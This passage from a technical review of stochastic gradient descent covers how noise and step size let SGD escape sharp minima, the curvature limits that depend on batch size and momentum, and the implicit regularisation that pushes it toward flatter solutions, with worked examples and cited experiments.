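The last two runs also ended in flatter regions. In the third row, removing the covariances removed the benefit, so the diagonal of Σ isn't enough to produce it. In a larger image network, VGG-11, SGD ended about 3 and 6 percentage points above training with isotropic noise of equal size on two photograph datasets. These results are good evidence that the direction of the noise matters, but they don't show that SGD crossed a barrier, because it could have drifted to a flatter part of a connected low-loss region.

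Xie and colleagues measured waiting times directly, using a ten-dimensional test function with several minima and small networks trained on four tabular datasets, with 100 repetitions per setting. The logarithm of the escape rate fell in proportion to B and to 1/η, as the formula predicts, over waits of 50 to 100,000 steps. When they multiplied the curvature by a factor k, the logarithm also fell in proportion to 1/k. With injected noise of constant size, the rate rose only in proportion to k.

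The experiment changed the curvature by multiplying every parameter by √k inside the loss function, which sharpens the barrier top as much as the valley floor. The results therefore support the formula's dependence on overall curvature, but they can't show that the sharpness of the minimum alone has an exponential effect.

### Noise that shrinks with the loss

For squared error, Mori and colleagues derived a noise covariance of (2L/B)H, which makes D equal to ηhL/B. D now changes along the path, so the exponent is the sum of many small climbs, each divided by the D at that height. This gives

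the integral of L′/D = (B/(ηh)) × ln(L(b)/L(a)).

The exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the wait grows as

(L(b)/L(a))^(B/(ηh)).

The wait depends on the ratio of the losses, not their difference. With B = 10, η = 0.1 and h = 4, the ratio is raised to the power 25. A barrier that raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.1 therefore multiplies the wait by 11, while a barrier of the same height that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by 34 million. At a minimum with zero loss, the wait is infinite because there is no noise.

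In the full formula, the power is B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where n is the number of steep directions. In this example the power reaches zero at n = 52, and Mori and colleagues conclude that a minimum with more than 52 steep directions is unstable. SGD would then favor minima that are steep in few directions as well as minima that are less steep.

To test the formula, they trained a ten-unit network to tell even from odd MNIST digits until the loss settled at about 0.035. They then changed η, set B to 10, and recorded how long the loss took to rise above various thresholds. The average time over 100 runs followed the predicted power laws with h set to its measured value of 95.6 and n set to 9. They chose n to fit the results, though it is close to an estimate of about 10 from the Hessian. The experiment supports the noise model more than the escape law built on it, because it measured when the loss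 reached a threshold rather than when SGD crossed a barrier.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review published in November 2026, supports the power law for squared error. For that loss, the power law is the better choice when the loss changes by a large factor during the climb. When the loss changes by only a few percent, the noise hardly changes, so the two laws are nearly the same.

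### The dispute over rare large jumps

With Gaussian noise, very large gradient errors are so improbable that SGD has to climb the barrier in many small steps. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a jump longer than r falls only as r^(−α), with α below 2. A single jump can then carry SGD out of the valley. The escape time is roughly the wait for a jump longer than the distance to the barrier, so it grows as that distance to the power α. With α = 1.5, doubling the width of the valley makes the escape time 2.8 times as long, while doubling the height of the barrier hardly changes it.

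*On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an extended version of the work, reports strongly non-Gaussian noise in every configuration tested. Larger batches barely changed α, which is surprising because averaging more examples should make the noise more Gaussian.

Xie and colleagues object to the 2019 analysis because it treated the noise values from all of a network's parameters as draws from one distribution. Pooling the values this way can make them look heavy-tailed even when the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 99% of parameters and 10 for the rest, the pooled values have a standard deviation of about 1. About 0.6% of them lie more than five standard deviations from zero, some 10,000 times the share in a single Gaussian.

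This also explains why batch size made so little difference. A larger batch shrinks the noise in every parameter by the same factor, so the pooled distribution keeps its shape. When Xie and colleagues instead measured the length of the noise vector across many mini-batches for a network trained on MNIST, its distribution looked Gaussian for batches above 16. A finite training set can't produce noise with infinite variance, although jumps could still be large enough to matter.

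Papers still report heavy tails, but often using the same method. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports them in a small language model and estimates α as the 2019 work did. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates α by pooling the coordinates of each matrix's gradient noise, and calls the estimate descriptive. Neither estimate resolves the objection. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) proposes adding large jumps deliberately, by multiplying the difference between a small-batch and a large-batch gradient by a heavy-tailed random number.

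The distribution of the parameters can have heavy tails even if the gradient noise does not, because noise that grows with the loss is strongest when the parameters are already far from the minimum. For linear regression, Mori and colleagues find that the long-run density of the parameters is proportional to L^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηh). At ηh = 0.4, φ is 3.5 for a batch of one and 26 for a batch of ten, so the tail quickly becomes negligible as the batch grows.

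Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, saw a similar dependence on batch size when they trained 256 copies of a small network to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The losses across the copies had heavier tails at smaller batches. They explain that each step multiplies a displacement by a random factor that depends on the curvature of that mini-batch's loss, so a series of large factors can carry a few copies very far.

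### Valley choice early in training

The escape laws describe a long wait in a fixed valley. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when SGD settles into a valley. They trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST with B = 50 and η = 0.05, saved checkpoints during training, and continued from each one with full-batch gradient descent. Without sampling noise, the network descends to the bottom of the valley it is in, so the endpoint identifies the valley.

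Later checkpoints led to flatter endpoints with lower test loss, with flatness measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

Yang and colleagues judged whether two endpoints were the same solution by comparing the test images that each one misclassified. Comparing parameters would be unreliable, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the network's predictions. Their similarity score is the number of images that both endpoints misclassify, divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. Endpoints with 150 and 160 errors, 120 of them shared, score 120/190 ≈ 0.63. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which all endpoints are highly similar to one another.

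In 20 runs from the same starting point, the endpoints became flatter until about the freezing time and changed much less afterwards. Freezing usually happened by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

They then varied η from 0.002 to 0.1 and B from 10 to 500, again with 20 runs per setting. The freezing time, multiplied by η to convert it to training time, rose with η/B. Stronger noise also led to flatter final solutions that were further apart. Average test accuracy hardly varied, but the best accuracy among the 20 runs improved. That improvement is weak evidence of better generalisation, because the best result tends to be higher when runs vary more, even if their average is the same.

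The experiment shows convincingly that the valley where SGD ends up can still change early in training, and that noise prolongs this period. It is less clear that the network crosses barriers. Early checkpoints may lie above the point where the valleys separate, so that a small sideways push changes the destination without any climb. There were barriers on the direct path between the endpoints of separate runs, but a path around them can still exist.

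Yang and colleagues explain the results with a two-parameter model in which one valley splits into a sharp and a flat branch of equal depth, and the noise variance is proportional to curvature. If the landscape did not change, stronger noise would weaken the preference for the flat branch. For example, with curvatures of 4 and 2, a barrier of 0.1 and η = 0.1, SGD would in the long run spend 99.5% of its time in the flat branch with B = 10, but 94% with B = 5. If the noise were equally large in both branches, SGD would spend 67% of its time in the flat branch.

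This only seems to contradict the network experiments, in which stronger noise led to flatter solutions. In the model, the barrier grows and both branches flatten as training proceeds, so the wait in each branch gets longer until crossings stop. Stronger noise delays that point, by which time the preference for the flat branch is greater. According to their approximate formula, if the flat branch has half the curvature of the sharp one, quadrupling the noise halves the odds of ending in the sharp branch. In simulations of 2,000 runs per setting, crossings also stopped later and more runs ended in the flat branch as the noise increased.

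### Whether the escape laws apply to real training

The Kramers law assumes that escapes are rare, but it is useful only if they also happen within the run. In the valley with h = 4, η = 0.1 and B = 10, the exponent is 50ΔL. Escapes are not rare if the exponent is below about 3, and the average wait exceeds 100,000 steps if it is above 9. In a run of 100,000 steps, the law is therefore useful for barriers between about 0.06 and 0.18. SGD crosses lower barriers almost at once and effectively never crosses higher ones during the run.

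Small errors in the noise estimate also change the predicted escape time greatly. If the predicted exponent is 10, overestimating the noise by 25% makes the predicted time about 12 times too short. Most estimates of how Σ relates to H in real networks are less accurate than that. The law is therefore better for comparing valleys or batch sizes than for predicting a number of steps.

Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, argue that real training does not last long enough to reach the stationary distribution that the Kramers derivation assumes. They instead start SGD at the minimum and score each path out of the valley by how unlikely the required noise is. The path with the least unlikely noise determines how long SGD takes to escape.

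Their exponent is proportional to h^(−1/2) instead of h^(−1) because they divide by the square root of the noise covariance when defining the action of an escape path, while the standard definition uses the covariance itself. In one dimension, the standard action gives 2BΔL/(ηh) again. Their method does not assume a stationary distribution, but it still assumes a fixed valley and noise so weak that escape takes exponentially long.

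The sideways correction also fails when minima form a connected surface, because it divides by the determinant of the Hessian at the minimum, which is zero if any direction is flat. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) provides a replacement for some of these cases, but not yet for SGD, whose noise varies with position.

Evidence from Yang and colleagues suggests that SGD can change valleys only early in training, while the landscape is changing fast. In that period, the laws can indicate how the crossing rate depends on B and η at a given moment, but they do not predict the final valley without a model of how the barriers grow. Late in training, they mostly predict that SGD will stay where it is. Zhu and colleagues found that tr(HΣ) had fallen by a factor of 10 million by the end of their SGD run, and took this to mean that escape had become almost impossible.

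### Separating noise from step size

SGD can also leave a valley without help from noise, because gradient descent is unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Schmid and Murray include both effects in equations for the average position m of many runs and the covariance of their positions. With one parameter, c is the variance between runs, and near the bottom of a valley it changes per unit of training time by

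(−2h + ηh²)c + ησ²/B.

This is the one-step variance rule behind the noise floor, rewritten per unit of training time. The term ηh²c, which the SDE lacks, makes any initial spread grow once ηh exceeds 2, even with no sampling noise. (The equations also include smaller terms for differences in curvature between mini-batches.)

Because of this spread, the average position moves downhill on L + ½ch instead of L. The added term is larger where the curvature is higher, so it pushes the runs towards flatter regions.

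Schmid and Murray show how a large step size can cause escape, using a one-parameter loss with a sharp local minimum and a broad global one. They start 10,000 runs close together and use the full gradient, so there is no sampling noise. The curvature at the sharp minimum is roughly 100. With η = 0.01, the curvature limit 2/η is 200, and the runs settle in the sharp minimum. With η = 0.1, the limit falls to 20, and the runs escape to the broad minimum within 50 steps. The equations predict the start of the escape, but c then grows so large that the equations have to be restarted from the simulated positions.

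The equations can't predict how long a barrier crossing takes because they describe the runs only by their average and covariance. Those two quantities don't show whether 1% of the runs have crossed into another valley. In the 4,753-parameter digit network, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value at low and moderate noise, but the predictions failed at small batches, where the losses had heavy tails.

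The two kinds of escape depend differently on η and B. In the valley with curvature 4 and a barrier of 0.1:

| Learning rate | Batch size | ηh | Kramers exponent | Expected escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | Through noise, after about 2,300 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 10 | Through noise, after about 350,000 steps |
| 0.6 | 60 | 2.4 | 5 | Through step size, within about ten steps |

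The first and last rows have the same η/B and the same Kramers exponent, so the ratio alone cannot identify the cause.

Two continuations from a saved checkpoint can show whether noise carried SGD out of a sharp valley. The first switches to the full gradient and keeps η the same. If the network still leaves the valley, noise is not needed. The second uses the linear scaling rule to reduce η and B together, which shortens the steps without changing the noise per unit of training time, and runs for the same training time. If the network leaves only in the second, noise caused the escape. If it leaves in neither, the original escape needed both long steps and sampling noise, which can happen because differences in curvature between mini-batches make SGD unstable below the full-gradient limit.

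## Finding how much curvature SGD can tolerate at a given batch size

A step that is too long for the curvature overshoots the bottom of a valley and ends higher on the opposite wall. Repeated overshooting carries the parameters out of the valley within a few steps, much faster than barrier crossing. For full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature at which the parameters stay in the valley depends only on the learning rate η. For SGD, this limit also depends on how much the curvature differs between mini-batches.

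### The full-batch limit and the edge of stability

Along a direction of curvature h, a full-gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the sharpness must stay below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Each step shrinks the distance by 10% at h = 19 but increases it by 10% at h = 21, which compounds to a 117-fold increase over 50 steps.

Gradient descent tends to end close to this limit. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, trained small networks on 1,000 images with squared error and the full gradient, until the loss was below 0.0001. The average sharpness over five runs was:

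| Learning rate | 2/η | Clothing images | CIFAR-10, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Flatter minima existed, since the runs with larger learning rates reached them. Gradient descent with a small η doesn't reach them because it tends to increase the sharpness as it lowers the loss, which is called progressive sharpening. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, it hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021.

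Training survives at the edge because overshooting lowers the sharpness S. A displacement x along the steepest direction adds ½Sx² to the loss, so the gradient now also pushes the other parameters towards smaller S. Let p be the rate at which S would rise without overshooting, per unit of training time, and let q be the squared length of the gradient of S. Then S changes at the rate

p − ½qx².

Meanwhile, x² grows if S is above 2/η and shrinks if S is below it. Schmid and Murray show that S and x² both stop changing when S = 2/η and, apart from a small correction, x² = 2p/q.

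### When examples differ in curvature

Suppose the loss on example i is ½aᵢx². Every example then has its minimum at x = 0, so the model interpolates the data. Let the curvatures aᵢ have mean h and variance s². The curvature of a mini-batch of B independent draws has mean h and variance s²/B, and one step multiplies x by 1 minus η times that curvature. On average, it multiplies x² by

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B.

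This factor is at most 1 if

η ≤ 2h / (h² + s²/B).

Wu, Ma and E derived this condition for batches sampled without replacement, where s²/B is multiplied by (N − B)/(N − 1). This factor is zero for the full batch, so the variance vanishes and the limit is 2/h.

If a tenth of the examples have curvature 10 and the rest have none, then h = 1 and s² = 9:

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
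|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 1.6 |
| Full batch | 2.0 |

For small batches the limit is roughly 2hB/s², so it grows in proportion to B, as the learning rate does under the linear scaling rule. Beyond B = s²/h², which is 9 here, increasing the batch size raises the limit less and less.

The gradient noise is zero at x = 0 but grows in proportion to |x|, so above the limit SGD amplifies even a tiny displacement on average. Measuring Σ at the minimum would not reveal this.

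The condition describes the average of x² over many runs, and a few runs can dominate that average. At B = 9 and η = 1.2, the average of x² grows by 48% per step, but |x| in a typical run shrinks by about 24% per step. The rare runs still matter in a neural network, because one large jump can move the parameters to a different region.

We can also solve for the curvature that a given learning rate tolerates. If the spread of the curvatures is a fixed multiple of their mean, s = rh, the condition becomes

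h ≤ (2/η) / (1 + r²/B).

With r = 3, SGD tolerates 10% of the full-batch limit at B = 1 and 50% at B = 9. Wu, Ma and E found that mean and spread were roughly proportional across the networks they trained. They measured spread as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of (average of Hᵢ²) − H², where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i.

With many parameters, the theory sets two separate limits, 2/η for the sharpness and about √B/η for the spread. One test started SGD from minima that full-batch training had found at η = 0.1, where the sharpness was just under 20. The spread was 45.2 for clothing images and 51.7 for a version with 200 randomly labelled images added. At the same η, the limit on the spread is 10 for B = 1, 20 for B = 4 and 100 for B = 100. As predicted, SGD left both minima at B = 1 and B = 4, and it stayed at B = 100 in the test with random labels. The one-dimensional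 formula would have wrongly predicted escape in that last case. It can be too strict if the average curvature and the spread are largest in different directions.

### Bounds that cover many directions

Wu, Wang and Su use the alignment between noise and curvature to limit all the eigenvalues together. They assume squared error, a minimum with zero loss, and parameters close enough to that minimum that the model is nearly linear. They also assume that the ratio of tr(ΣH) to 2L tr(H²) is at least μ₀. This ratio would be 1 if the noise covariance Σ were exactly 2LH, and in their experiments with a convolutional network it stayed near 1 as the model grew more than 100-fold.

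The proof looks only at the loss that noise adds in one step, ½η² tr(ΣH)/B. Under the alignment assumption, this is at least

η²μ₀‖H‖²L/B,

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the factor multiplying L exceeds 1, noise alone makes the expected loss grow at every step. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀).

With η = 0.1, B = 4 and μ₀ = 1, the limit is 20. A minimum with four eigenvalues of 15 has a norm of 30, so it is unstable even though each eigenvalue is below 2/η. The expected loss there grows at least 2.25-fold per step, so it rises from one millionth to 1 within about 17 steps. This escape is much faster than barrier crossing because its duration grows only with the logarithm of the height to climb. If the noise didn't grow with the loss, the expected loss could rise at most linearly with the number of steps.

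When Wu, Wang and Su switched several small models from full-batch training to SGD at the same learning rate, the loss became high within ten steps. For VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10, the norm stayed below the bound, and it came close to the bound for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The bound is looser for large batches because the proof leaves out overshooting caused by the full gradient. With a single steep direction and μ₀ = 1, the bound is stricter than 2/η only for batches smaller than 4.

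For batches of one example, the trace of H gives a simpler limit. Near a zero-loss minimum, the squared error on one example curves only along the gradient of its prediction, ∇f, with curvature |∇f|². The average of |∇f|² over examples is the trace. If all the examples have the same |∇f|², a step on any of them overshoots and increases the error on that example once the trace exceeds 2/η. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives this limit on the trace for stable minima, regardless of model or training set size.

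Evidence suggests that SGD reaches such limits as well as staying within them. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) reports experiments on networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with various learning rates η. At batch sizes B = 1 and B = 2, a curvature measure derived from the stability condition ended at 2/η.

### Batch Sharpness

These limits apply at a minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that plays the role of sharpness throughout training. Their measure, Batch Sharpness, is

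E[gᵀH_B g] / E|g|²,

where g is a mini-batch gradient and H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the same mini-batch. It is the curvature that a mini-batch step meets on its own loss surface, with more weight on batches that have long gradients. For instance, if two batches have squared gradient lengths of 4 and 1 and curvatures of 30 and 10 along their gradients, the Batch Sharpness is (4 × 30 + 1 × 10)/5 = 26.

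Near a zero-loss minimum, Batch Sharpness for a batch of one is about the trace of H if the examples have similar prediction gradients. For the full batch, it is the curvature along G, which can't exceed the sharpness. At fixed parameters, Batch Sharpness is therefore higher for small batches than for large ones.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and plain SGD, varying the learning rate and batch size. Batch Sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η at every batch size. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time, at a lower level for smaller batches. Above a certain batch size, this level approached its value under full-batch training.

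If Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η, then to second order a step raises, on average, the loss on the batch that produced it. Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that exceeding 2/η by more than a term proportional to η makes the mini-batch gradients grow exponentially. The 2/η threshold is approximate. In the one-dimensional example with B = 9, Batch Sharpness is 2.44, which suggests a limit of 0.82 on η, but the average of x² shrinks at every learning rate below 1.

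### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

SGD with a constant learning rate never comes to rest when the gradients disagree, so oscillation alone is no sign of instability. Even a measurement of 2/η can mislead. When the loss has stopped falling, the terms of its one-step expansion cancel on average, which gives

E[gᵀHg] / |G|² = 2/η,

with numerator and denominator each averaged over time. This ratio uses the full-batch Hessian and divides by the squared length of the full gradient. For the loss ½x² with η = 0.1, B = 1 and a noise variance of 4, it is 4.21/0.21 = 20, although the curvature is only 1. Batch Sharpness is also 1, far below the limit.

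Andreyev and Beneventano call such oscillation noise-driven. In curvature-driven oscillation, the steps overshoot because the mini-batch curvature is at the limit. Changing η or B partway through a run distinguishes the two:

| Change | Noise-driven | Curvature-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Larger η or smaller B | The oscillations widen and settle | The loss spikes and the parameters move to a flatter region |
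| Smaller η or larger B | The oscillations narrow | The sharpness starts rising again |

In their networks, increasing η or decreasing B caused a spike only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. Before that, the change only widened the oscillations. After a spike, Batch Sharpness settled near the new 2/η.

The batch-size changes are the strongest evidence that full-batch sharpness is not what limits training. Reducing B caused a spike, even though it did not immediately change either that sharpness or 2/η. The final sharpness also depended on the run's history. After η was reduced, the sharpness rose but levelled off below the value that a run with the smaller η from the start would have reached.

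### How far below 2/η the sharpness settles

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a formula for the gap between 2/η and the full-batch sharpness. They add gradient noise to the balance between overshooting and progressive sharpening. Write S = 2/η + y, and let c be the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the steepest direction. A step turns x into

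−(1 + ηy)x − ηe,

where the error e has variance c. The sharpness stays constant on average only if the average of x² is 2p/q, as before. For x² to stay constant too,

2p/q = (1 + ηy)² × 2p/q + η²c.

The noise adds η²c at every step, so the other term must shrink x², which requires a negative y. For small ηy, the solution is

y = −ηqc/(4p).

The gap is therefore ηqc/(4p). Since c is proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size should double the gap if p and q stay the same. The derivation treats p, q and the steepest direction as constant, and assumes that fluctuations in S are nearly unrelated to those in x².

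Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, plain SGD and η = 0.01, so 2/η = 200. A fully connected tanh network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with B = 1,000 and 190.8 with B = 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with B = 50.

For the tanh network, the gap below the full-batch result fell as B^(−1.27), compared with B^(−1) in the formula. The noise variance c fell as B^(−1.21). Sampling without repeats explains part of the difference, since it lowers the variance by an extra 20% when a batch contains 1,000 of the 5,000 images.

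Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law, but they measured the gap from 2/η. Measured that way, the tanh network's gap would be 9.2 at B = 50 and −7.4 at B = 1,000, and no power law can fit a gap that changes sign. The choice of baseline may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

The tests support the direction of the effect and its rough dependence on batch size, but not the absolute size the formula predicts. Measurements of p along the SGD path were often negative, whereas the theory needs a positive value on a smoother reference path. With B = 200, the gap shrank from 4.3 to 2.3 as η rose from 0.005 to 0.02. The formula predicts that it would have quadrupled if p, q and c were constant, so at least one of them must change substantially with η. When the convolutional network used cross-entropy, its sharpness peaked at about 100 and fell below 20 at every batch size,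 so it never reached the edge and the formula didn't apply.

It is also unclear whether gradient noise or variation in curvature between batches lowers the sharpness more. Liao and colleagues' formula includes only gradient noise. When Andreyev and Beneventano added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. It settled lower only when they randomly reweighted the examples, which varies the curvature as well as the gradient. But their Gaussian noise was either equal in all directions or independent between parameters, so it probably had much less variance along the steepest direction than SGD noise does. The formula predicts that such noise would keep the sharpness only slightly below 2/η.

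### Momentum

Many deep-learning libraries implement momentum by adding each new gradient to β times the old sum, then multiplying the sum by η. With the full batch, this raises the curvature limit from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite effect with small batches, where Batch Sharpness settled near

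2(1 − β)/η.

With η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the large-batch level is 950 and the small-batch level is 50, compared with 500 for plain SGD. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the small-batch level applied up to a batch size of about 16, and the transition to the large-batch level was broad.

They explain this with the one-dimensional interpolating problem, where the stability limit becomes

1/η_max = h/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2Bh(1 − β)).

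Without momentum, this is the earlier condition. With h = 1 and s² = 9, the largest stable learning rates are:

| Batch size | No momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 171 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Full batch | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Momentum does harm at small batches because it sums the gradients, which makes the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), or ten times η for β = 0.9. If we average them instead, momentum leaves the term for differences in curvature unchanged and relaxes the other term. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) reports the same pattern in its model, where momentum raises the limit that curvature sets on the learning rate but not the limit set by noise.

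Andreyev and colleagues confirmed the role of the effective learning rate at B = 4. Momentum SGD with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 settled at about the same full-batch sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01, though the two runs followed different paths. In another run with B = 16, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 caused a loss spike, as did raising η or reducing B.

No theorem yet links Batch Sharpness directly to instability under momentum, and the experiments cover only small image classifiers trained with squared error. The 2026 studies average each batch's curvature without weighting it by gradient length. In the two-batch example above, that gives 20 instead of 26, so the 2026 values are not strictly comparable with those from 2024.

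### Checking a run against the limit

For plain SGD, the following test shows whether curvature limits the learning rate:

1. Save a checkpoint and draw at least 30 mini-batches of the size used in training. On each one, compute the gradient g and the product H_B g, which takes roughly one extra backward pass and does not require storing the Hessian.

2. Divide the sum of gᵀH_B g over the batches by the sum of |g|². Repeat at several checkpoints to see whether the result has levelled off near 2/η.

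3. Continue from the last checkpoint in three ways: with no change, with η raised by half, and with B halved. A spike followed by a lower full-batch sharpness indicates a curvature limit. If the loss only settles at a somewhat higher level, noise is the more likely cause of the oscillation.

4. If curvature is the limit, reduce η or increase B to stop the spikes. The extra room may not last, because the sharpness can rise until Batch Sharpness reaches the limit again.

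## Working out which of several equally good minima the noise favours

Limits on curvature rule out the sharpest minima, but a large network has many others with the same training loss. Where these minima are connected, SGD can move between them without crossing a loss barrier, and gradient noise can give that movement a consistent direction.

### Surfaces of minima

A single-output model that fits N examples exactly satisfies N equations, one per example. If it has d parameters and the gradients of its N predictions are linearly independent, the solutions form a surface with d − N dimensions, as Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that surface has 950,000 dimensions. It may have several separate pieces, but earlier experiments cited in the paper found simple paths of low loss between the minima of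 neural networks.

The full gradient is zero everywhere on the surface, so full-batch gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches. SGD can keep drifting if some noise remains there. For small η, this drift takes about 1/η² steps, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with 1/η.

### A valley with two parameters

Take a model whose only prediction is the product uv, with a target of 1 and the loss ½(uv − 1)². Every point with uv = 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25).

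With label noise, the label at each step is 1 + ε, where ε is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ². The residual is r = uv − 1 − ε and the gradient is r × (v, u). At a minimum r is −ε, so the trace of Σ is σ²(u² + v²). The Hessian there has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), with eigenvalues 0 along the valley and u² + v² across it. Moving from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) therefore lowers the Hessian trace from about 16 to 2, and the trace of Σ by the same factor.

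SGD makes this move. One step turns u into u − ηrv and v into v − ηru. When we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

Without noise, r is zero at a minimum and nothing changes. With noise, the difference between u² and v² shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step, whatever the sign of ε. Meanwhile the ordinary gradient keeps uv close to 1. For η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, a run that starts at (4, 0.25) gives approximately:

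| Steps | Hessian trace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 | 2.1 |

A displacement across the valley fades much faster, in about six steps at the starting point.

### How random errors produce a steady drift

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) explains the drift by separating these two time scales. Noise makes the parameters jitter across the valley, where the curvature is h. As at the edge of stability, a displacement x adds ½hx² to the loss, which pushes the parameters towards smaller h. Because the push depends on x², displacements to either side push the parameters in the same direction.

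The calculation of the noise floor gives the strength of the push. Label noise has variance σ²h/B across the valley, so the average of x² settles at ησ²/(B(2 − ηh)). For small ηh this is ησ²/(2B), whatever the curvature. The average push is then the same as if the loss contained an extra term

(ησ²/4B) × h,

or (ησ²/4B) tr(H) when there are several steep directions. Nothing along the valley opposes the push, so it accumulates.

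### The modified loss

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derive a similar penalty without assuming label noise. They look for a smooth path that passes close to the points SGD visits, then work out which loss this path descends.

In the full-batch case, a path that follows −G continuously for a time η ends, to second order, at w − ηG + ½η²HG. The last term appears because the gradient changes along the path. A gradient descent step ends at w − ηG instead. To match it, the path needs an extra velocity of −½ηHG, which equals −(η/4) times the gradient of |G|². Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately like continuous descent on L + (η/4)|G|².

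For SGD, consider an epoch of M batches with gradients g₁, …, g_M and Hessians H₁, …, H_M, all evaluated at the starting point. Each batch acts on parameters that the earlier batches have already moved, so the epoch ends near

w − η(g₁ + … + g_M) + η² × the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs with k before j.

Now average over all orders of the batches. Every order has a reverse, so each ordered pair contributes half the time, and the sum becomes

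½(M²HG − the sum of Hₖgₖ).

The continuous path on L for the same total time, Mη, already includes the first part. The second part is −¼ times the gradient of the sum of |gₖ|². Spreading its effect over the epoch gives the modified loss:

L + (η/4) × the average of |gₖ|².

The average squared length of a mini-batch gradient is |G|² plus the trace of C, so for random batches of distinct examples the modified loss is

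L + (η/4)|G|² + (η/4) × (tr(Σ)/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1).

The |G|² term is zero at every minimum of L, so only the covariance term can favour one minimum over another. For large N, its strength depends on η/B. In the uv valley it equals (ησ²/4B)(u² + v²), the same penalty as before. At any minimum that interpolates the training data, Σ is zero and the covariance term takes its lowest possible value, so the modified loss doesn't favour any of these minima over the others.

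The 2018 workshop paper *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2021) had already derived the covariance term by comparing two half-batch steps with two full-batch steps. On average over training sets, the half-batch steps behave as if the loss contained an extra term η tr(Σ)/(4N), which agrees with the difference between the two modified losses above. Roberts concluded that noise causes drift as well as diffusion, and that theories that assume a constant Σ omit the drift.

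### Adding the penalty explicitly

If the modified loss is right, adding the penalty to the training loss should reproduce the effect of a larger learning rate. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs, with a batch size of 32 and constant learning rates, and without batch normalisation or momentum.

With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of η = 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. At η = 2⁻⁹, an eighth of that value, adding a penalty equal to the average of ¼|gₖ|² multiplied by an adjustable strength raised test accuracy, and the best strength was also 2⁻⁶. The penalty removed most of the benefit of large steps. The learning rate with the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one with the highest training accuracy without the penalty, but both were 2⁻⁸ with it. At a fixed learning rate, different batch sizes gave similar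 accuracy when the strength grew in proportion to the batch size B.

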